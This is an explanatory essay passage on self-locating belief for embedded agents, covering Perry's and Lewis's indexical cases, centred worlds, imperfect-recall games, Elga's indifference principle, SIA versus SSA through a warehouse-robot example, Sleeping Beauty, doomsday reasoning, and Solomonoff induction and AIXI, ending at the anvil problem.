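# How an embedded agent locates itself within the world it acts in

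## Why a complete map does not tell the agent where it is

An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it models and acts on. People are embedded agents, and so is a robot whose computer stands in the same building as the boxes it moves. Such an agent has a world model, a description of how the world might be and how it develops, which ought to include the agent itself. Self-location is the answer to the question "which thing in this world am I, and at what moment?" Philosophers of language and mind have discussed self-locating belief for half a century, largely through short stories about people who lose track of themselves. Agent foundations, a younger field that looks for a mathematical account of what an agent is, ran into the same question because its standard models leave the agent out of the world.

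### Agents outside and inside their world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) draw the contrast with two characters in *Embedded Agency*. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. For him, the game is a function from button presses to pixels, and he plays well by choosing the presses that yield the best results. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

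Emmy is inside the world she wants to improve. She can't treat that world as a function and choose its inputs, and her choice of action is itself a fact about the world. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of her situation: she has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about and change herself, and she is made of the same kinds of parts as her environment.

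Alexei's formal counterpart is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which learns by weighing up every computable environment. If the agent performs the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$, the weight AIXI gives to receiving a particular series of observations $o$ and rewards $r$ is

$$\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $q$ is a program that stands for a possible environment, $U$ is a universal computer that runs it, and $\ell(q)$ is the program's length, with shorter programs getting more weight. AIXI picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. The agent appears in this formula only as the source of the $a$'s and the recipient of the $o$'s and $r$'s. No $q$ has to contain the agent's body or processor. *Embedded World-Models*, a companion text by Demski and Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares this to a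 world with a slot that the agent fits into. *Agents over Cartesian world models* builds the slot into its definitions, which put environment states and the agent's internal states in two separate sets and supply a ready-made function called "observe".

An agent in a slot has no use for self-location, since it is whatever sits in the slot. Emmy has no slot. Her world is large enough to hold other copies of her, and if two robots run the same source code and have had the same experiences, a description of the world that lists both robots does not single out one of them as the reader of the description. The forum essay *Anthropics and embedded agency* observes that this problem of copies keeps turning up in anthropics too, the study of how to reason from the fact that one exists as a particular observer. (Its author nonetheless thinks that researchers dismiss the outside picture too quickly.)

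*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) partly includes the agent in its own model of the universe. One factor of the model predicts what the agent will perceive, and the other, the "self-model", predicts what it will do. This gives the agent more self-knowledge than AIXI has, but it can predict its own actions and perceptions without knowing which machine in the building is producing them.

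No embedded agent could have a complete map of its world, because the map would have to include the agent's head and therefore the map itself. MIRI treats this as a serious obstacle in its own right, but it is separate from the problem of self-location. The philosophers' cases are useful here because the agent in them has this impossible map and still does not know where it is.

### The shopper, the amnesiac and the two gods

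The best known of these cases comes from *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), in which the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each lap. Eventually he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, and he stopped and straightened the sack.

Perry had believed from the beginning, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he realized that he was that shopper. The natural way to describe his new belief is "I am making a mess", and Perry argues by trying to replace the "I" and failing. "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry, which brings the "I" back. "The only bearded philosopher in the Safeway is making a mess" likewise explains it only if he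 believed that he was that philosopher. This description could also be false while "I am making a mess" was true, since he might have forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different store. A belief about the right man is not enough either. If there had been mirrors at the ends of the aisle, he could have pointed at his own reflection without recognizing it, said truly "he is making a mess", and walked faster to catch the man he saw.

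"Now" and "here" are hard to replace in the same way. A professor who has known all morning that the meeting starts at noon stays seated until he comes to believe that it starts now. Two lost campers can both believe everything in the same guidebook and still disagree about which lake they are standing beside.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, takes up Perry's story of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but however much he reads, he may still not know that he is Lingens or that this is aisle five on floor six. Lewis remarks that the library has plenty of books but no little maps with a dot marking the map's location. He then imagines two gods who know every truth about the world they share. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest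 and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would know more than before, even though he already knew every fact about the world.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) points to a weakness in the examples that depend on ignorance. Lingens can probably describe himself in a way that fits nobody else, as the bearded man in the plaid shirt who is reading a biography of Lingens, and then work out where he is from ordinary information about where that man is. Ruling this out requires adding duplicates or omniscient gods, and a reader may well distrust intuitions about those. Another of Perry's cases needs neither. A bear attacks one of two hikers. Both hikers have the same beliefs about the world, including which of them the bear is attacking, but it makes sense for the one under attack to curl into a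 ball and the other to run for help. The worry about duplicates also has less force for agents that are programs, because anyone can copy a program.

Other critics agree that something is missing but dispute what it is. In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), Ruth Millikan denies that acting in the world generally requires an agent to take account of the relation between a word like "I" and the thing it picks out. *The roots of self-awareness*, by Anderson and Perlis, supports the point with a machine version of the shopper, a robot named JP-B4 that is leaking oil. Under its rules, anything that leaks oil needs repair, and the robot should find anything that needs repair, grab it and tow it to the shop. If "I am leaking oil" is added to its beliefs, the robot searches for an object called I and reports that it cannot find one. If the towing routine is instead rewritten so that the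 name "JP-B4" makes the robot drive itself to the shop, it behaves correctly without any "I" among its beliefs. The robot needs some symbol with the right connection to its own wheels, and the word "I" is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

Anderson and Perlis add that Perry never held that a thinker needs the word "I" to have the thought, and Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, still maintains that there are essential indexicals in the sense he intended. The robot JP-B4 demystifies the "I", but a complete map still does not tell the agent where it is. If someone copied JP-B4's whole program into a second, identical body, the wiring in each body would make the symbol "JP-B4" drive that body's own wheels. Neither copy could tell from the symbol which of the two bodies on its map it drives.

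### Centred worlds

Philosophers represent the missing item with a centred world, which is a possible world together with a marked individual and a marked time in it, usually written as a triple $\langle w, t, i \rangle$. Lewis traces the device to W. V. Quine, who considered a cat that is being chased by a dog and wants to be safe on the roof. A world could contain one such cat on a roof and another just like it in a dog's jaws. Whether this is a world the cat wants or one it fears depends on which of the two is marked as the cat in question. Marking the cat on the roof gives a centred world that the cat wants, and marking the other gives one that it fears.

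Ordinary beliefs about the world rule out whole worlds, while a self-locating belief can rule out one centre and keep another in the same world. The two gods lack this kind of knowledge because they have narrowed the possibilities to one world but still have two centres. Perry prefers to treat what is believed as an ordinary fact and locate the difference in the mental state through which the person believes it. Lewis concedes that Perry's scheme works as well as his own and objects only that it is more complicated. Centred worlds are more convenient for questions about action because one can list them and assign a value to each.

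Lewis works through the case of Lingens, an amnesiac who knows he is either in the Stanford library, where the way out is downstairs, or on a low floor of the Widener library, where the way out is up. Lingens has also read that each building contains a lost amnesiac, and has worked out that he is one of the two. Each amnesiac may go up or down, which makes four kinds of world, and Lingens may be either man in each, which makes eight cases. In a world where both men go down, the outcome is good for Lingens if he is the man at Stanford and bad if he is the man at Widener. Lewis says these two cases lie about 3,000 miles apart within one world, so distinguishing worlds from one another cannot separate them.

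Lewis thought decision theory could stay almost unchanged if probabilities were assigned to centred worlds instead of worlds. Others doubt that such probabilities exist. Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that when an agent is uncertain only about its location, no way of assigning them is ever rationally compelling.

### Decision trees and information sets

Game theorists have their own notation for the same difficulty. A decision tree is a diagram of chance events and choices that branches from a single starting point. A node is one point in the tree, here usually a point where the agent chooses. An information set is a group of nodes that the agent cannot tell apart from what it observes and remembers. If somebody tosses a coin, covers it and asks you to call it, the tree has one node for you after heads and another after tails, and both belong to the same information set. *Imperfect-Recall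 Games* (2024) requires the same actions to be available at every node in an information set. Otherwise, the agent could tell nodes apart by the actions available to it.

With the covered coin, at most one of the two nodes ever occurs. But one history of the world can also pass through the same information set several times. For example, a night porter might pass a light switch twice on his round, each time having forgotten whether he has been there before. Game theorists call this absentmindedness, and *Imperfect-Recall Games* measures its degree by the largest number of nodes in the set that lie on one path through the tree, which is two for the porter. A complete account of the porter's night would list both passes, but it would not help him decide whether this is the first.

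Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, warned that information sets need careful interpretation when agents can forget. Their example of an absent-minded driver has become a standard puzzle because the driver may want to abandon his plan even though his preferences haven't changed and he has learned only that it is his turn to act. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* replies that one can and should set up decision problems so that no information set contains two nodes on the same path, and that the paradox then disappears. That may be right as advice on drawing decision trees, but anyone redrawing the tree must first decide what counts as one decision by one decision maker, which is much of what is in dispute for an agent with copies.

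Absentminded information sets also arise naturally for such agents. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), players run simulations of their own game before they act, and a player inside a simulation cannot recall the selves higher up in the hierarchy. According to the paper, there is one natural way to assign probabilities to where one is when an information set is free of absentmindedness, and most of the rival methods agree on it, but they disagree once absentmindedness is present.

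### What the agent takes itself to be, and what it would see

"The agent" is a less clear description of what to find on the map than it has seemed so far. An agent's self-conception is what it takes itself to be, such as a body, a stream of sensations, one run of a program, or the program itself. A run is one execution of the agent's program, in the ordinary world or in a simulation. The forum post *An informal definition of goals for embedded agents* describes an embedded agent as a division of the world into the agent, the rest, and the interactions between them, and a self-conception specifies where that division falls.

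Lewis's example of an insomniac shows how much depends on what counts as the agent. The man lies awake all night and wonders what time it is. He knows the date, the place and the whole course of his life, including this sleepless night. If he is a person who lasts for decades, he has nothing left to find out about his location. But the part of him that exists at 3:49 a.m. does not know the time. *You Only Get One Shot* recommends thinking of embedded agents in a similar way, with short-lived "actor-moments" as the basic units, each of which acts once and then becomes part of the world's history. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent larger than one body. They note that a robot with an exact copy may think of itself as controlling only its own body or both, depending on how it draws the boundary around "yourself".

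A self-conception still does not connect the map with anything the agent perceives. For that it needs an observer rule, also called a bridge rule, which says for a given world and self-conception which sensory input the agent would receive. Put two cameras in one room, one facing the door and one facing the window. A full description of the room implies both pictures. To get a prediction of *the* picture, one must add which camera is meant and how light in the room becomes an image in it. *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents* (2026) has a compact version of such a rule,

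$$o_i^t \sim O_i(\,\cdot \mid x_t, \Xi_i),$$

where $x_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $\Xi_i$ is the make-up of observer $i$ (its body, its senses and the actions open to it), and $O_i$ gives the probability of each input $o_i^t$. The same $x_t$ with a different $\Xi_i$ gives a different input. The "observe" function of the outside agent was a rule of this kind that came free with the model. An embedded agent has to find one, and MIRI suggests that it might keep three things apart: what it knows of itself by introspection, its hypotheses about the universe, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects them. MIRI leaves open whether that is the right structure at all.

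How an agent should predict its input depends on what it takes itself to be. An agent that takes itself to be a body with a lens should predict its input from the light that falls on the lens. If it takes itself to be a run of a program, it should predict from whatever bits arrive at the program's input, which may come from a lens or from a file someone has loaded.

### The robot in the warehouse

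Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. A robot's program runs once in a warehouse either way, and twice more in a simulator if the coin lands tails. Every run receives the same camera image and has no memory of any other run. The program then outputs either "move" or "check". "Move" gains 3 in the warehouse and loses $c$ in each simulated run, while "check" gives 0 everywhere. The program's goal adds up the gains and losses from all the runs that take place.

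| Coin | Where the run takes place | "Move" | "Check" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Warehouse | +3 | 0 |
| Tails | Warehouse | +3 | 0 |
| Tails | Simulator, first run | −*c* | 0 |
| Tails | Simulator, second run | −*c* | 0 |

The program's world model contains the full set-up from the last two paragraphs, including the coin, the simulator, the image and the payoffs. Each row of the table is a centred world. There are two worlds and four centres, so the program does not know how the coin landed or which run this is. Learning that the coin landed heads would settle both questions. Learning that it landed tails would complete the program's map of the world but leave three places on the map where it might be.

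The example's decision tree has a chance event followed by one node on the heads branch and three on the tails branch. (The tree must put the three in some order, but the order doesn't affect the payoffs.) All four nodes belong to one information set, and its degree of absentmindedness is three. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) distinguishes the probability of reaching an information set from the expected number of visits to it, and the two differ only where there is absentmindedness. Here the program reaches the set with probability 1, and the expected number of visits is $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 3 = 2$. It is still disputed which of these figures should guide an agent's beliefs about where it is.

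The answer to "where am I?" also depends on what the agent takes itself to be. If it is the metal body in the warehouse, it has only one possible location, however the coin landed. If it is a single run, it has four. If it is the program itself, it is present in every run that occurs, so it has no single location to find. The agent cannot use the camera image to choose among these possibilities, because an observer rule for any of the four runs predicts that same image.

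Now that the image has arrived, where should the agent think it is, and should it output "move" or "check"? On one view, the agent should assign probabilities to the places it might be. Supporters of this view disagree over whether to use SSA, which divides a world's probability among the observers in it that the agent might be, or SIA, which also favours worlds with more such observers. On a second view, every hypothesis about the world must include its own observer rule, and the agent locates itself by learning which pairs of world and rule predict its input well. On a third, the agent is wherever its computation runs, so locating it means finding the physical processes that carry out that computation. On a fourth, the agent compares policies, which are complete plans for every possible observation, and chooses one by its overall results without ever settling which run it is.

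## The view that location is a matter of degrees of belief

The warehouse robot already has a probability for the coin. On the first of the four views, it should treat "which run is this?" as the same kind of question and assign a probability to each of the four rows of the table.

The best argument for this view is that the robot cannot separate the question of where it is from the question of how the coin landed. If it learned that it was in the simulator, it would know that the coin had landed tails. If it learned that it was in the warehouse, it could not work out whether to change its mind about the coin without some prior opinion about how likely each position was. Evidence also bears on location in the usual way. If simulated images flicker slightly more often than real ones, a flicker gives the robot a reason to think that it is in the simulator, and the strength of that reason depends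 on the two frequencies, as with a medical test. The robot also has to choose an output. "Move" has a good result in one place and a bad result in another, so it would be odd if the chance of being in each place had no bearing on the choice.

### Believing as placing oneself

Lewis's theory of belief treats beliefs about location much like any others. He holds that to believe anything is to ascribe a property to oneself. Somebody who believes that a glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does. Lingens, once he knows where he is, ascribes to himself the property of being on floor six. The first property belongs to everyone in a world or to no one in it, while the second belongs to only some people, but Lewis sees no reason to restrict belief to the first sort. He finds the same pattern in desire. A saintly crusader who wants to live in a world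 without avoidable misery and a snob who wants to live in a better part of town both want to have a certain location.

The agent then assigns degrees of belief to centred worlds. The robot's probability of being in the warehouse is the sum of its probabilities for the centred worlds whose marked run is there. Lewis expected the rest of decision theory to carry over, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the rule for updating beliefs does not. Under the standard Bayesian rule, conditionalization, an agent who learns $E$ replaces its probability for $H$ with its old probability for $H$ given $E$. Under this rule, anything with probability 1 keeps it for ever. But a professor who is certain at half past eleven that it is not yet noon should no longer be certain of that half an hour later. Philosophers broadly agree that the rule needs amending but disagree about how. An agent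 that has lost track of its position therefore cannot rely on the ordinary rule to update its beliefs.

### Dr Evil's duplicate

Dr Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when a letter arrives from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force has built a replica of the battlestation and put a duplicate of him, Dup, in it. Dup has exactly the same experiences as Dr Evil, including reading this letter. If Dup does not surrender within ten minutes, his captors will torture him. Dr Evil knows that the Force never misleads anyone.

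*Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, the paper by the philosopher Adam Elga that the case comes from, concludes that Dr Evil should surrender. He could tell himself that he is Dr Evil, that nobody can reach him, and that he need not worry about what happens to Dup, but his memories of a villainous childhood are no evidence that he is Dr Evil rather than Dup, because Dup has them too. Elga compares him to O'Leary, a man locked in the boot of his car who knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, having forgotten the first waking. When O'Leary wakes at one, he remembers no earlier waking, but that is no reason for him to think it is one o'clock, since he would remember none at two either.

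Elga's indifference principle specifies how much credence each possibility should get: "Similar centered worlds deserve equal credence." Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the individuals they mark cannot tell their situations apart. Dr Evil should therefore give probability 1/2 to being Dup. Surrendering would end his plan if he is Dr Evil but spare him torture if he is Dup. As the two are equally likely, he should surrender if the torture would be the greater loss, even though the letter has not weakened his battlestation.

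Elga's principle applies only to someone who already believes that his own world contains others in his state. An example is the maintenance man in a story of Hartry Field's, who dusts some brains in vats and notices that they are all running a program labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". Elga rejects as absurd the stronger claim that everyone must give equal probability to an ordinary life and to a different possible world in which he is a deluded brain in a vat.

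Elga argues for the principle by adding a coin. Researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep and also toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, which has no effect on the duplication. On waking, Al has four positions to consider: heads and he is Al ($HA$), heads and he is the duplicate ($HD$), and likewise $TA$ and $TD$ for tails. His probability for heads should still be 10%. It should also be 10% if he finds out that he is Al. Finally, and more controversially, Elga says it should be 10% if Al finds out that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. The last two claims together give

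$$\frac{P(HA)}{P(HA)+P(TA)}=\frac{P(HA)}{P(HA)+P(TD)}=0.1$$

so $TA$ and $TD$ must be equally likely. Tails has 90% in total, which means 45% for each, and $HA$ and $HD$ then get 5% each. Al is as likely to be the duplicate as the original.

To defend the controversial claim, Elga changes the story so that only Al wakes up after heads and only the duplicate after tails. Whoever wakes will remember being Al. If he trusted that memory, he would conclude that the coin had landed heads, and Al could have foreseen the night before that someone would wake up and conclude this however the coin landed. Elga infers that the memory is no evidence about the coin. A critic can reply that it is weak evidence for heads, in which case the probability of heads would be slightly above 10% and the equality would no longer hold. Elga considers and rejects this intermediate position, but he seems to have no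 reason to exclude it except the conviction that the two men's positions deserve equal treatment, which is what he set out to prove.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects more generally that indifference principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty and lead to incoherent views in some paradoxical cases. Roughly, risk means knowing the odds, and uncertainty means having no odds to go on. Not knowing which of two men one is does seem more like having no odds than like rolling a die. But Dr Evil has ten minutes to decide, and any unequal split of his belief would need a reason that he does not have.

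Elga is uneasy about the principle's consequences. Dr Evil could have protected himself beforehand by stocking his battlestation with brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as his own and due to be tortured if it surrendered. With 198 of them, he would have a 1 in 200 chance of being Dup and a 198 in 200 chance of being one of the brains, so he would not surrender. The Force could then build thousands of brains of its own, and Dr Evil could build millions. Whoever can make the most copies can steer an agent that reasons like this, which is the idea behind simulation attacks.

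### SIA and SSA in the warehouse

Indifference divides a world's probability among the positions in it, but does not determine how much each world should get in the first place. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, writes the two leading answers in a common notation. Let $p(w)$ be the prior probability of world $w$, based on everything except the agent's own position. Let $n(w)$ be the number of observers in $w$ whom the agent might be, given its evidence. Let $r(w)$ be the number of observers in its reference class, a possibly wider group from which it regards itself as a random draw. Then

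$$P_{\text{SIA}}(w)=\frac{p(w)\,n(w)}{\sum_v p(v)\,n(v)}\qquad\qquad P_{\text{SSA}}(w)=\frac{p(w)\,\dfrac{n(w)}{r(w)}}{\sum_v p(v)\,\dfrac{n(v)}{r(v)}}$$

Under either rule, the agent finishes by dividing each world's probability equally among the $n(w)$ positions.

In the warehouse example, all the runs receive the same image, so $n$ is 1 after heads and 3 after tails. SIA weights the heads and tails worlds 1 to 3, so heads gets 1/4 and each of the three runs after tails also gets 1/4. If the reference class for SSA is the runs in the example, every run matches the robot's evidence, so $n/r$ is 1 in both worlds and heads and tails each stay at 1/2. The three runs after tails share the 1/2 for tails.

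| Position | SIA | SSA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, warehouse | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Tails, warehouse | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Tails, simulator, first run | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Tails, simulator, second run | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| **In the warehouse, however the coin fell** | **1/2** | **2/3** |

In a decision tree, SIA divides the chance of reaching each node by the expected number of visits to the information set. Here the chance is 1/2 for all four nodes, and the expected number of visits is 2.

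Carlsmith gives an example against dropping both rules and having the agent keep its prior for the coin whatever it sees. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people either way. After heads he gives one person a red jacket and the rest blue ones, and after tails he gives everyone a red one. Someone who wakes up in a red jacket has surely learned something about the coin. Both SIA and SSA give heads a probability of 1/11. SIA uses the number of people in red, which is one after heads and ten after tails, while SSA uses the share of people in red, which is a tenth after heads and the whole group after tails. The two rules disagree only when the worlds differ in their number of observers.

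### The same split in Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers know the disagreement mostly from a puzzle that *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) introduced to them. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. After heads, they wake her once, on Monday. After tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. What probability should she give to heads when she wakes? Game theorists had already described an essentially identical problem in a paper on the absent-minded driver, according to *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (Barlow, 2024).

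Elga argues for 1/3, the SIA answer, from two premises. If the coin landed tails, Monday and Tuesday are equally likely, by indifference. If it is Monday, heads and tails are equally likely, because the researchers wake her on Monday either way and could toss the coin afterwards. The three possible wakings are therefore equally likely. Lewis's answer is 1/2, as under SSA. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends him with Bayes' theorem. Beauty was certain to wake however the coin landed, so waking gives her no evidence about the toss. Carlsmith defends 1/3 by replying that Beauty should think of herself as one waking moment, which might never have existed and had more chances to exist after tails. This is coherent, but it makes the probabilities depend on a particular self-conception, and someone who thinks of herself as the woman who went to bed on Sunday has no obvious reason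 to accept it.

The dispute continues after a quarter of a century. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) supports Elga's answer of 1/3, partly because an outsider who found Beauty awake would also arrive at it. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) notes that some people think the question has no determinate answer. Counting frequencies does not settle the dispute, because both sides agree that if the experiment were repeated every week, the coin would land heads in half of the weeks and a third of the wakings would fall in those weeks. Bets do not settle it either because, as Barlow points out, one must first say how Beauty should regard the winnings and losses of her other selves.

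Barlow's contribution is to show what each side gives up. In his set-up, applied to the warehouse, an engineer outside the experiment telephones the warehouse. A run will answer whichever way the coin fell, so the engineer learns nothing about the coin and stays at 1/2. The robot that takes the call learns that it is in the warehouse. The two can now pool everything they know, so one would expect them to agree about the coin. They do under SIA, where the robot's probability for heads becomes $\tfrac14\div\tfrac12=\tfrac12$, but not under SSA, where it becomes $\tfrac12\div\tfrac23=\tfrac34$.

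Before the call, by contrast, a robot that follows SSA agrees with the engineer that the probability of heads is 1/2, while one that follows SIA puts it at 1/4. Barlow proves that no assignment of probabilities can satisfy indifference and also match the outsider both before and after such a call, unless the number of observers (given that there are any) is the same however the experiment turns out. If the robot drops the demand for agreement before the call, SIA's assignment is the only one left in this example. He thinks there are strong reasons to drop it. Before the call, the robot and the engineer are in different situations, since the robot's existence in some positions depends on the coin. Afterwards, it is difficult to name anything about the coin that one knows and the other doesn't. This evidence favors SIA over SSA, at least in small examples.

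### The presumptuous philosopher

SIA has implausible consequences when theories imply very large numbers of observers. Nick Bostrom imagines physicists who have narrowed cosmology down to two theories, one implying a trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion. The evidence is evenly balanced, and the physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between the theories. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely. Even if the experiment favoured the first theory by a million to one, her odds would still be a million to one for the second.

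The robot would be in the same position if the simulator ran its program a million times after tails. It would have to conclude, merely from the fact that it was running, that a fair coin had almost certainly landed tails. Barlow adds that, with some plausible extensions, the same reasoning leads to complete certainty, without any observations, that the universe is infinite.

Carlsmith, who favours SIA, calls this a very bad result but tries to soften it. He notes that nobody should be completely sure of SIA, so a sensible person would be less confident in the larger universe than the philosopher is. He also thinks it unfair to imagine her losing bet after bet, since such a run of losses is unlikely if SIA is right. His main reply is that SSA is presumptuous as well. Suppose that Earth sits at the centre of a finite universe under both theories, and that the larger universe just has more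 inhabitants further out. Suppose also that everyone can tell whether they are at the centre. SIA then gives neither theory an advantage, because the extra people are not people we might be. Under SSA, we should be nearly certain that the universe is the small one, because we would be a much smaller fraction of all observers in the larger one. We would again reach this near certainty before anyone had run the experiment.

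This reply removes one motive for giving up SIA, which was the hope that SSA would leave cosmological questions to cosmologists, but it does not make the philosopher's confidence any more reasonable.

### Doomsday and the reference class

SSA's version of the problem is the doomsday argument. Suppose, using Carlsmith's figures, that humanity will either die out after about 200 billion people have lived or flourish until there have been 200 trillion, and that the ordinary evidence gives early extinction a 10% chance. If the reference class is all humans, someone alive now makes up a thousand times larger a share of it if extinction comes early. SSA therefore raises the odds of early extinction from 1 to 9 to 1,000 to 9, a probability of about 99%, without any new evidence about weapons or diseases. Under SIA the probability stays at 10%, since the number of people in one's own situation is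 the same on both hypotheses.

The warehouse version is stranger still, because the coin may not have been tossed yet. Suppose the warehouse run comes first, the toss is the next day, and the robot is told this. Under SSA, its probability for heads is 3/4, as it was after the telephone call. If a million simulated runs would follow tails, the robot should be practically certain that tomorrow's fair coin will land heads. Carlsmith extends this to a boulder rolling towards a puppy. An onlooker who follows SSA and firmly resolves to create a trillion new people unless the boulder swerves should expect it to swerve.

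Defenders of SSA can escape some of these results through their choice of reference class, but the freedom to choose is itself a problem. Suppose God creates one human and nine chimpanzees if a coin lands heads, and ten humans if it lands tails. A human who includes chimpanzees in the class should assign heads a probability of 1/11, while one who leaves them out should assign 1/2. Counting only observers in exactly one's own situation would avoid the choice, but it would make $n/r$ always 1, so the person in the red jacket would learn nothing from its colour. The class must therefore include observers the agent knows it is not, and it is unclear which ones. Bostrom compares choosing a class to choosing a prior, since reasonable people may start from different ones and strong evidence will often bring them to agree anyway. Carlsmith accepts that the comparison helps, but he considers a second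 subjective ingredient a serious drawback when nobody can say what it represents.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, offer a better reply. They imagine Alice, who was born in Wales and knows nothing about the populations of countries. If she regards herself as a random draw from the combined population of Wales and the United States, her birth in Wales is evidence that the Welsh share is high. If every share was equally likely beforehand, her probability that Wales is the larger country rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If she widens the class to the United Kingdom and North America, the formula changes, but the Welsh share of the new total is the British share of it multiplied by the Welsh share of Britain. The wider class adds a separate unknown, and what Alice learns about the smaller groups stays the same. Brewer and colleagues conclude that the choice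 of class makes no difference to substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. They also argue that the reasoning does not depend on consciousness, since one could draw conclusions about rocks in general from a particular rock in the same way.

For the robot, though, the choice of class can matter, because the wider population may depend on the same coin that the robot is asking about. Suppose that after tails the simulator also runs the program six more times with a different camera image. If those runs are outside the class, the robot's probability of being in the warehouse is still 2/3. If they are inside, $n/r$ after tails falls to 3/9, the probability of heads rises to 3/4, and the probability of being in the warehouse becomes $\tfrac34+\tfrac1{12}=\tfrac56$. SIA gives 1/2 throughout. The proviso that the class be large enough would presumably favour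 counting the extra runs, but it leaves unclear whether to count a chess program that the simulator might also be running, and Brewer and colleagues leave a formal theory of the subject to later work.

### Who is on the list

Both formulas need the number $n(w)$, which one can read off the table in the warehouse case because somebody has already listed the runs and stipulated that they all receive the same image. Probability theory supplies neither the list nor the stipulation. The list of candidates depends on what the robot takes itself to be. If it takes itself to be the metal body, the warehouse has probability 1 under either rule, and if it takes itself to be the program, there is nothing to distribute probability over. Even if the candidates are single runs, it is uncertain how to count them. Carlsmith counts moments, so ten minutes of an observer's time count ten times as much as one,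 but he says that he has no particular method for counting them. It is unclear whether a simulator that works at half speed, or performs every step twice to check for errors, contains more of the robot's moments or the same number.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a position that rejects the list. The paper's example is the Boltzmann brain, a brain that forms by a chance fluctuation of matter, complete with false memories. The usual question is whether you are such a brain or an ordinary observer with the same memories. The position holds that you are neither, and that you are instead your "self state", the information you have at the moment. The proper question is then what information you are likely to receive next. This view still allows probabilities, but they are probabilities of future experience and do not depend on $n(w)$.

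Even if the robot decides that it is a single run, it still needs an observer rule to tell which runs to count. A physical description of the simulator's voltages and memory chips does not supply that rule.

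## The view that every hypothesis needs a rule linking the senses to the world

On a second view, the agent learns the observer rule along with everything else, and its location follows from the rule it settles on. If the best rule reads a memory bank in the simulator, the robot should think it is in the simulator. This view grew out of a theory of prediction that has no observer rules, and the failures of that theory are the main argument for adding them.

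### Predicting a stream of bits

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff posed the problem of prediction in a simple form. A predictor receives one bit at a time from an unknown source and must state, before each bit, the probability that it will be a 1. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes the idealised solution, known as Solomonoff induction. The predictor starts with every program that could be producing the bits and gives a program of length $\ell$ the weight $2^{-\ell}$. Whenever a bit arrives, it deletes the programs that would have printed a different one. The probability it assigns to a 1 coming next is the share of the remaining weight held by programs that print a 1 next.

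Suppose the bits so far are 010101. A 10-bit program that prints 01 forever fits them, and so does a 16-bit program that prints 010101 and then only 1s. If these were the only two candidates, the odds that the next bit is a 0 would be $2^{-10}$ to $2^{-16}$, or 64 to 1. If a 1 came next, it would rule out the shorter program and leave all the probability on the longer one.

Halving the weight for each extra bit is a numerical version of Ockham's razor. The number of possible programs doubles with every bit of length, so long programs can't all weigh as much as short ones. The weight $2^{-\ell}$ is also the chance of producing a given program by tossing a coin for each of its bits. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the bits. MIRI puts the guarantee in terms of trust in experts, with each program treated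 as an expert. The predictor's total loss exceeds any one program's by at most the negative base-2 logarithm of that program's starting weight. For a 300-bit program, that is 300 bits over the entire future. Losing one bit to a program means having given the data half the probability that the program gave it. No real computer can carry out the procedure, because it would need to know what every program eventually prints.

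AIXI gives the same weights to programs that take its actions as input. It works out the best series of actions up to some horizon, performs the first, and starts again when the next observation arrives.

One of AIXI's programs may well simulate a warehouse with a robot in it, but the agent's actions still enter that program from outside, whatever happens to the simulated robot's processor. Soares gives an example where this matters. An agent can take one prize from a box of ten, or crack the box and take all ten, which requires a very long calculation. The box has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. The same output, "crack the box", earns ten prizes or none, depending on how much heat the agent gave off during the calculation. AIXI's programs receive only the output, so none of them can represent this game.

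The problem is worse if the agent has a finite computer. Soares imagines an inductor that considers only programs that run for at most $t$ steps between one bit and the next. The inductor needs more than $t$ steps to check them all, and so does any world that contains it. The inductor therefore gives probability zero to every world in which it exists.

### The anvil problem

Critics of AIXI usually illustrate the point with a robot that has AIXI's computer inside it and an anvil within reach. AIXI has never seen what happens when an anvil lands on that computer, so it may drop the anvil on it to find out.

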